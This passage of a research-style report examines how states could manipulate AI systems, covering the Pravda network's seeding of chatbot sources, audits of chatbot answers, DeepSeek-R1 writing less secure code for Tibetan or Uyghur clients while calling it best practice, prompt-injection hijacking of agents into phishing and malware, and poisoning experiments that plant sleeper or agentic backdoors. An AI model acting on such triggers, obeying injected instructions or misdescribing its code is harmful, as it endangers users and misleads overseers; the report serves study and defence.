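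That is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware. As Kasabji points out, such an attack may involve no malicious program, stolen password or compromised account for existing security tools to find. An organisation that never reads its agents' memories would have little chance of noticing one. If it did notice one, the work of Xu and colleagues suggests that it might blame its own staff.

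A state with a particular target would have good reason to prefer a planted false record to self-spreading text. It could put the record where only one ministry's agent was likely to read it, then wait. Self-spreading text would reach agents the state had not chosen, and each copy would give someone else a chance to find and publish it.

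## The Pravda network and Russian influence on chatbot answers

A state that wants to influence what millions of people read about a war can publish its stories where popular chatbots look for information, without poisoning any agent's memory. The best-documented attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of Russian websites unrelated to the older Pravda.ru. Its operator is known and has ties to Russia. It is still disputed whether the operator is targeting language models and how much their answers have changed.

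### The sites and the company that runs them

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites, which at first carried local news from Russian and Ukrainian towns. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine, they began to target occupied Ukrainian territory, and later the Western countries that supported Ukraine. The sites published no original material; automated systems copied and translated content from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels.

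"Pravda" is the part of this network aimed at audiences abroad. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted 97 such sites at 182 web addresses (*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, 2025). The sites covered nearly every country in Europe and many in Africa, and some were devoted to NATO or President Macron, or aimed at Basque speakers. The same article often appeared on many of them.

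The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours and scaled up the average of 213 per site. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample, and without it the estimate would be about 2 million. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten put together, so the true total was probably higher. Pulse-Z cites a later count, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, of up to 23,000 articles a day.

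Output has dropped on at least one of the network's sites. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that the German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or roughly 730 a day, but averaged about 100 a day this June.

In a second report, VIGINUM (2024) traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had worked for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed government there. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, also found technical links between the network and TigerWeb. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025 for running the network, according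 to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

This is good evidence of who maintains the sites but weaker evidence of who directs them. VIGINUM noticed strong similarities between the sites and another network, Inforos, and suggested that TigerWeb might be working for a client, whom VIGINUM could not identify.

### Evidence that language models are the audience

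VIGINUM first thought that the network's main aim was to present the invasion favourably and denigrate Ukraine, and that its operators used search engine optimisation (designing pages to rank highly in search results) to reach a wide audience.

The American Sunlight Project suggested in February 2025 that the network's main audience was automated, and called the technique LLM grooming. Its best evidence is that the sites serve people badly. They have no search function, their photographs overlap the text, and scrolling often fails. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked to the network had eight subscribers or fewer. The operators kept adding sites and languages anyway, which makes more sense if they expected software to read them.

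But it would also make sense if someone paid TigerWeb by the article. The American Sunlight Project itself says the operators may also want to saturate the internet so that people and other publications come across the material, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places. Its argument from timing is also weak. It notes that the Pravda sites appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, but the wider network had already been spreading propaganda for a year. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers refer only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

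NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says it has confirmed that the Pravda network intends to influence chatbots. Its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) relies partly on a talk by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Pravda sites have carried his stories, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs the network or advises its owner. His talk shows that the idea was circulating among Russian officials, but it does not confirm the network's intent.

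Leaked documents from another organisation, the Social Design Agency, give more direct evidence of plans to influence chatbots. The agency is a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions, and the US Justice Department has described it as part of an influence campaign organised by the Russian government. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's analysis of 73 of the agency's documents, dated May 2023 to April 2026. One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, and for edits to at least 100 items a month, to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. Another proposed an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia, less than two months before a parliamentary election. Bloomberg found three similar sites, which their hosting company later blocked.

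These documents are partly proposals to a client, so the agency had reason to promise more than it could deliver, and it is unclear from the summary whether the agency ever built the German pages. But the documents do show that a contractor for the Russian government planned to influence AI systems. No comparable document about the Pravda network is public, and the evidence that its operators intend to influence AI systems is circumstantial.

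### Retrieval and training

Pravda sites have carried a false story that a Ukrainian official stole $46 million. If someone asks a chatbot about the story and it searches the web, the results enter its prompt, just as a web page enters a coding agent's prompt when the agent reads it. A Pravda article can therefore affect answers soon after publication, once a search engine has indexed it. It stops affecting them when the search engine drops the page or the chatbot's developer blocks the site.

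Blocking the network's domains is a limited remedy. According to NewsGuard, the operators keep adding new ones, and the stories remain available from the outlets that the network copies. For example, Centrum.cz reports that when an Estonian journalist at the newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT about people in Estonia who were promoting the Kremlin's views, it repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, which is also a major source for Pravda.

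The other route is through training. Developers often take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects roughly 2 billion pages a month. An article published today could influence a model only after its developer had gathered the page, kept it through filtering and finished training, which may take many months. The model could then repeat the claim without searching, so the user would have no link to check, and blocking the website would not remove the claim from the model's weights. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says that only a full retraining can fix this. That is probably too strong, because developers adjust models after the main stage of training, and a live search can supply better information.

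The material can also reach chatbots by either route through other publications. The American Sunlight Project cites earlier findings that Wikipedia articles used the network's pages as sources. A chatbot that never retrieves a Pravda page may still use a Wikipedia article that relies on one.

### NewsGuard's audit and the data-void reply

NewsGuard published the first large test in March 2025. It questioned ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, about 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. It used three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request from someone who wanted to produce disinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard judged that 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the claim, 48.22% rebutted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six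 answers linked to Pravda articles.

The widely quoted 33% does not measure an ordinary user's risk, because two-thirds of the prompts either assumed the claim was true or tried to spread it. NewsGuard published no results by type of prompt, but almost all of the 151 answers it counted as failures (33.55%) could have come from the 300 leading and malign prompts. However, when NewsGuard simply asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four chatbots said they had. NewsGuard also scored strictly, counting an answer as a failure if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution.

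*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested the same problem on 22 April 2025 and got a very different result. It put 13 questions to each of four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2), four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited Pravda in support of a false claim.

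Part of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for a ban that never happened. One cited three Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of their 32 answers cited Pravda. NewsGuard's report had been public for almost seven weeks by then, so news coverage rebutting the story may also have contributed to the difference.

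Chatbots linked to Pravda sites more often when a claim was obscure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked three questions about well-known claims, five about obscure ones found only on pro-Kremlin sites, and five taken from NewsGuard. Their breakdown, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows that the well-known claims drew no Pravda links in 96 answers, while the obscure ones drew 20 in 160 and NewsGuard's drew 14 in 160. No chatbot cited Pravda when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, but Copilot cited it in all eight of its answers when the question named Armenia instead. The researchers blame data voids, which are questions on which few reliable pages exist, so chatbots draw on poor sources.

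The citations behind the 8% average were unevenly distributed. Copilot produced 28 of the 34, and on three of the questions it cited Pravda every time. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. Copilot is unlikely to cite the network when asked an ordinary question about the war, but it may direct someone checking an obscure rumour to the site that spread it. Most of the answers that cited Pravda rejected the claim, but ten presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one warned that the site was known for disinformation.

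Gemini's results also raise a question for both explanations, because it gave about 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim and cited Pravda in none of them. Its errors may have come from other websites, from its training or from invention. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that invention was the main cause, because several chatbots confirmed the same claims and none made up web addresses, but they did not test this separately.

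They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all its questions, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard defends its prompts by saying that people use chatbots in all three ways. That is a good reason to test malign prompts, but not to average their results with those from neutral ones, because anyone who deliberately asks for disinformation already knows what they are getting.

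Alyukov and colleagues' argument against grooming is weaker than their measurements. They reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all kinds of questions, and that operators who wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But operators who copy everything will fill many voids without having to look for them. A weak site should also succeed first where it has the least competition. The magazine Riddle likewise considers the two sets of findings compatible, since propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. The data-void study explains when Pravda gets into an answer, but provides little evidence about why the operators publish so much.

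### Audits from late 2025 and 2026

Later audits have used newer models, more languages and other Russian sources. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models. It tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified a claim, and another 31% used the foundation's material without mentioning its origin. One of Mistral's models confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. OpenAI and Mistral replied that they were working to detect such material, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT cites its sources openly.

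The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for disinformation risk, found much higher rates in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics where it had first established that a data void existed. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers GDI counted. This supports the data-void explanation and shows that newer models still have the problem. The 70% figure covers only topics with data voids, so it doesn't measure how often Claude repeats Russian propaganda across all its answers about Russia. It also includes "contested" claims, a looser standard than counting only claims proven false.

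In NDR's much smaller test, chatbots cited the network in response to only two of 30 queries. The Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome compared answers across languages, asking six models about seven Russian narratives in Ukrainian, English and Russian. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that ChatGPT-5 and Claude were mostly accurate. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, repeated the Kremlin's line in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer the same share of the English questions. In one case Alice first wrote that Russian troops were responsible for the massacre in Bucha, then replaced the answer with a refusal. This looks like a filter at Yandex and may have had nothing to do with the Pravda network.

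| Audit | Chatbots | Questions and answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt; 450 answers | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 yes-or-no questions, 8 of them NewsGuard's or broad claims; 416 answers | Confirming the claim | 5% |
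| Policy Genome, via 24 Канал | 6 | 7 narratives in 3 languages; 126 answers | Two experts' ratings | Alice 86% in Russian; ChatGPT-5 and Claude mostly accurate |
| NDR, via Centrum.cz, 2026 | Several | 30 queries | Citing a Pravda site | 2 of 30 |
| Demos, via InternetUA, July 2026 | 5 | Claims from one sanctioned foundation; 3,000 answers | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 1 in 6 |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Topics with a known data void; 128 counted answers from each model | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |

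These results cannot show whether chatbots became more or less vulnerable between 2025 and 2026, because no two audits used both the same questions and the same rule. An auditor could measure the trend by putting one fixed set of questions to each new model and scoring the neutral and leading versions separately. None of the audits measured how often real users ask about such obscure claims.

Web traffic gives a little evidence about ordinary use. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sites under EU sanctions between October and December 2025. ChatGPT sent over 88,000 visits to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, though this was a tiny share of RT's traffic. Claude accounted for almost 10% of the visits that reached News Pravda through links, but that could be a small number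 of people because few visit the network. The figures exclude people who read a chatbot's answer without clicking a link.

### What models have absorbed in training

*Additional methodological details* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes four chatbots that could all search the web and automatically determined when to do so. An audit of this kind can't separate what a model found by searching from what it learned in training. DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive for evidence of training. It found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the whole archive in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages, which makes it easy for an automated collector to copy them all.

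The evidence does not establish DFRLab's conclusion that this material will "almost certainly" skew future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Forty thousand pages are about 1/50,000 of a single monthly crawl, though they would make up a much larger share of the text on an obscure Ukrainian rumour. Developers also filter what they take from the archive and remove duplicates, which make up most of the network's output.

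DFRLab could not test for Pravda directly because it needed a large model that had not yet been trained to act as a chatbot, and the one it chose, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on text gathered up to December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening of a known article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times that year.

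The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. Either way, the number of pages in the archive is a poor guide to what a model can reproduce.

A model that can recite an RT article may still say that the article's claim is false when asked directly, because its training data also included rebuttals. Researchers could show that the network had changed a model's answers through training by training two copies of a small model, one with Pravda's pages and one without, and asking both the same questions without web access. None of these studies did this. DFRLab cites the finding that about 250 documents can compromise a model, but that experiment planted a backdoor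 that needed a trigger, which is different from changing what a model says about a war.

Chinese propaganda has also reached a model's training data, apparently by accident. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media on sites with other names. Common Crawl holds many of their pages, but most are empty because the text loads through a script that its crawler does not run. Paid press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and Llama could reproduce one from the state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab reports no sign that the firms were targeting AI, and firms that were would be unlikely to publish articles in a form that the software gathering training data could not read.

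Several independent tests have found chatbots linking to the Pravda network, mainly in answer to obscure or leading questions. The Social Design Agency's intention to influence AI is on record, and the Pravda network's operators probably have the same aim, but no one has yet shown a lasting change in any model's weights. To find one, researchers would need access to models trained on web crawls from 2025 or later, before the developers turn those models into chatbots.

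## DeepSeek's less secure code after politically sensitive words

The operators of the Pravda network cannot control whether developers train on their pages. A developer chooses what its model learns, and a government with legal power over the developer can influence that choice without hacking anything. Chinese law requires AI services to conform politically. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote less secure software when a request mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

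### CrowdStrike's experiment

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the full-sized version. The researchers ran the model themselves, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could affect the answers.

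They wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They then added a phrase to the system prompt about who wanted the code, naming a type of organisation, a place or group, or both. The places and groups included the United States, Taiwan, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong and Islamic State. These details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. They gave each model every task five times with each of 121 wordings, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

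Another language model scored the code in each answer from 1 (most secure) to 5 (most vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without any added phrase, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative increase of about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike says mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure, but it gives no rates for them.

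In one example, R1 wrote secure code for processing PayPal payments until the researchers added that it was for a financial institution in Tibet. It then put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely and wrote invalid PHP, yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. The researchers repeated this request several times and found severe flaws each time, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

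R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, whereas Western models almost always agreed. Its visible reasoning sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive and a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. Since no outside filter was running, CrowdStrike concludes that this behaviour comes from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike compared R1 with leading models from many companies, but to save space it reported on only two of them, both popular Western open-weight models. It published those models' vulnerability rates without the added phrases but not with them, so readers can't tell how much of the effect is peculiar to DeepSeek. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training an existing model on R1's answers, and found much the same pattern, often in a more extreme form.

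### A backdoor, a side effect or an artefact

Some of the effect could be due to chance. Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap that large would appear about 3% of the time even if the words had no effect. Among 120 wordings, three or four would be expected to show such a gap by chance, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. But chance would produce gaps as often in prompts about hospitals and car makers as in prompts about Tibet, and CrowdStrike says the changes were concentrated in subjects that are sensitive in China. The average for all the wordings that mention Tibet would be much better evidence than the result for a single wording.

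The size of the effect is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, which covers an earlier release of CrowdStrike's results, gives a baseline of about 23%. The rate for Tibet would be less than a fifth higher than that. The automatic judge may also have contributed to the measured effect. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference, but the judge might have marked code more harshly when it mentioned Uyghurs, and 85 answers are too few to rule this out.

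A planted backdoor fits the results poorly. A saboteur would want the victim to use the code, so refusals and programs that do not run would defeat his purpose. He would also want a weakness he knew how to exploit, but R1 made various mistakes, and almost three-quarters of its answers for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable. The best argument for a backdoor is that a small rise in the error rate is easy to deny, as Stuxnet's developers understood. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, took CrowdStrike's report as a sign that Chinese models pose combined threats of influence and espionage. CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to produce insecure code.

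CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it plausible that the less secure code is a side effect of political training. It cites emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to give answers that suit the Chinese Communist Party, and R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then have made its code less secure.

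Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek strengthened the political training when it made R1. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor, and V3 censored far fewer of them. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on China-sensitive subjects differed from those of a mostly Western group of models, while the answers from the version of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, did not. If the weights alone caused the censorship, the AWS version should have shown it too, unless Amazon had changed the model or its settings. Neither study tested the models' code.

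The results for Islamic State suggest that R1 may write worse code for any client that its training has presented as dangerous. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the earlier release, reports that 42.1% of R1's code for the group was flawed and that R1 refused 61% of the requests. China bans Islamic State, but developers in any country would train a model to be wary of it. Political training may therefore only have added to the clients that R1 treats this way. If so, other companies' models could have the same fault, triggered by different names.

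Further tests could separate the explanations:

| Test | If DeepSeek planted a backdoor | If political training had a side effect | If the result is an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the experiment with wordings chosen in advance and hidden from the judge | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Sort the flaws by type | One exploitable weakness keeps appearing in working code | The flaws vary, and some code does not run | The flaws are the same as without the political words |
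| Try related words | Only certain words have an effect | The effect grows with how heavily China censors the subject | There is no consistent pattern |
| Train another model on politically conforming answers and leave its coding lessons alone | Its code stays the same | Its code gets worse when the words appear | Its code stays the same |

The last test would be the most useful, because researchers can run it without DeepSeek's help. If the other model's code also got worse, there would be little reason to suspect a backdoor. DeepSeek's training records could settle the question more directly. On the present evidence, a side effect of some kind is the most likely explanation, though chance and the judge may have made it look larger than it is.

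### Tests of DeepSeek's 2026 models

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the coding experiment, and the main safety tests of DeepSeek's 2026 models did not measure whether they write worse code for Tibetans. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but did not control, covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 tests in which Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, examined whether V4.1 Flash would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people.

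Both evaluators noticed that the models often seemed to recognise when they were being tested. Repeating CrowdStrike's experiment on a newer model would therefore require realistic tasks, since a model that recognised the test might be more careful than usual.

The political training that CrowdStrike suspects seems to have continued. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports on a study by the American company CTGT. In the study, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused politically sensitive questions or answered them in China's favour, for instance by denying that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. CTGT trained another model on V4 Flash's answers, but that model answered that there was evidence of the camps. So political bias does not always pass from one model to the next, although the coding problem did appear in the smaller R1.

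Chinese models also differ from one another, so a model can't be assumed to share R1's faults just because it comes from the same country. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of political questions to Chinese, American and other models, and separately gave them tasks that touched on politics only indirectly. Some of the Chinese models were willing to criticise their government. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered with a plain yes when asked whether China violates human rights.

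DeepSeek did not respond to questions from Semafor about censorship or from Reuters about Fangcun's tests. According to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have said they regularly test their systems and update safeguards. That statement does not address CrowdStrike's finding.

### The US government's evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, an updated R1, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions inserted by prompt injection. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as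 many inaccurate or misleading Chinese state narratives as the American ones.

These results concern a different danger from the one CrowdStrike reported. Any attacker, including one working against China, can exploit an agent that is easy to hijack, so the weakness is poor evidence that anyone in China intended it.

It is also not common to all Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test in a simulated office, where the attacker's instructions arrived in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Part of the remaining difference may be because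 CAISI ran the American models with their companies' additional safeguards and the Chinese models without any, as they would run if a user simply downloaded them.

How often a model repeats state narratives depends heavily on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives lower figures for DeepSeek V3.1, 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, but the scores are not comparable because CAISI expanded its set of questions between the two evaluations. CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such scores, so they do not show whether newer models have changed.

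CAISI is part of the US government, and the US is China's main rival in AI. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and notes that an independent index does not support CAISI's claim of a widening gap in ability. The hijacking test is also private, so outsiders cannot repeat it exactly. But CAISI has published findings that are awkward for American companies, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and an estimate that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. These findings make it less likely that CAISI simply produces the results its government wants.

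A fairer test of political bias would also cover American subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* did this with 100 questions on sensitive US topics and found no significant differences between the models, including R1. But most of the comparison models were Western, so the method could easily miss a bias they all shared.

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, warning that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. CrowdStrike's experiment supports this, since few coding tests mention Tibet. But the committee also wants the United States to build a competing open-weight model, which gives it a reason to stress the dangers of Chinese ones.

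### When the developer answers to a state

According to CrowdStrike, China's rules for generative AI require services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbid content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. They also require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A government with authority over the developer can demand this information and order changes to the training, while an outside attacker would have to steal the information and then find a way to poison the data or replace the weights.

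The rules are public, so users can expect Chinese models to avoid certain subjects and can choose another model for those. Openly required censorship is neither secret nor unauthorised, so it is not an attack on integrity in Banerjee and Aarne's sense. However, the provisions CrowdStrike cites do not call for insecure code. If officials had privately ordered DeepSeek to weaken software for Uyghurs, that would be a secret modification even though the developer made it. If the weaker code is an accident of training, Uyghur users would still have less secure software.

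A model's owner, as well as a government, can influence its training for political reasons. Uren (2025) describes both DeepSeek and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, as toeing the party line. A user who sees only the answers may not be able to tell whose preference they reflect.

An investigation of such a developer would find no break-in, and a checksum would only confirm that the user had the official model. The company's records might explain the behaviour, but the company may not be free to publish them. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that China's rules require companies to notify the authorities, but not necessarily the public, of serious cybersecurity incidents. Z.ai removed its public list of software flaws that its model had found and said that future findings would go through state databases.

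Open weights partly offset this secrecy. Researchers can test a downloaded model as often as they like, and it stays the same until they replace it. The developer of an online service can change the model at any time or give one customer a different version. CAISI tested downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 models and warns that the companies' own services may behave differently, so its results may not apply to offices that use them.

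## Poisoned training data and models with hidden loyalties

China's government can tell DeepSeek how to train its models, but a state that wants to change a foreign company's model would probably have to poison its training data. Researchers have used poisoned data in the laboratory to plant backdoors that stay hidden in ordinary use and, in one case, to create a limited form of secret loyalty. It is much less certain how well this would work against a commercial model whose developer filters the training data and keeps training the model.

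### How poisoned examples change a model

During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. For each token (a word or part of one), the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual text more likely. It processes planted documents the same way as any others. If the same kind of text follows a rare phrase in enough planted documents, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. The rest of the data does little to correct this because almost none of it contains the phrase.

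Fine-tuning turns the result into a useful assistant. It changes the weights in much the same way, but uses requests paired with good answers. Preference training may follow, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning may come next, rewarding the model for results such as code that passes its tests. A dishonest contractor could supply answers that are sound except when the trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text because most of it comes from private sources.

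Banerjee (2026) points out in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that companies keep training their leading models after release. Each update to an online service can therefore introduce new poisoned data or weaken a backdoor planted earlier.

### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, and 100 documents were too few to create it. Researchers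 had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so these documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests only when a trigger accompanied them. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, cites an even smaller number, about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, for a model that writes code.

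The 250-document result has limits that news reports and policy papers often leave out. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is of little use to a spy, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour might need more data. They did not put these models through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German.

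Even the largest of their models was also small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne note that frontier models train on trillions of tokens. In a set of 10 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up about one token in 24 million, and the experiments do not show whether a model would still learn the backdoor.

### What later training does to a backdoor

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave another. According to Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the experiment showed that the backdoor could persist through safety training, and that training the model against its bad behaviour could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the model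 and did not plant the backdoor during pre-training, so they did not show that an outsider could plant one by publishing text on the web.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since come much closer. They poisoned 0.1% of a pre-training set of 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. On 92.7% of the test prompts, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts. Clean training after the backdoor had emerged barely affected this rate, which was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

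Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the attacker's command, and they did about as well as clean ones on standard measures of ability. Even with the trigger, a test straight after pre-training would have shown little, because the backdoor became effective only after clean fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent.

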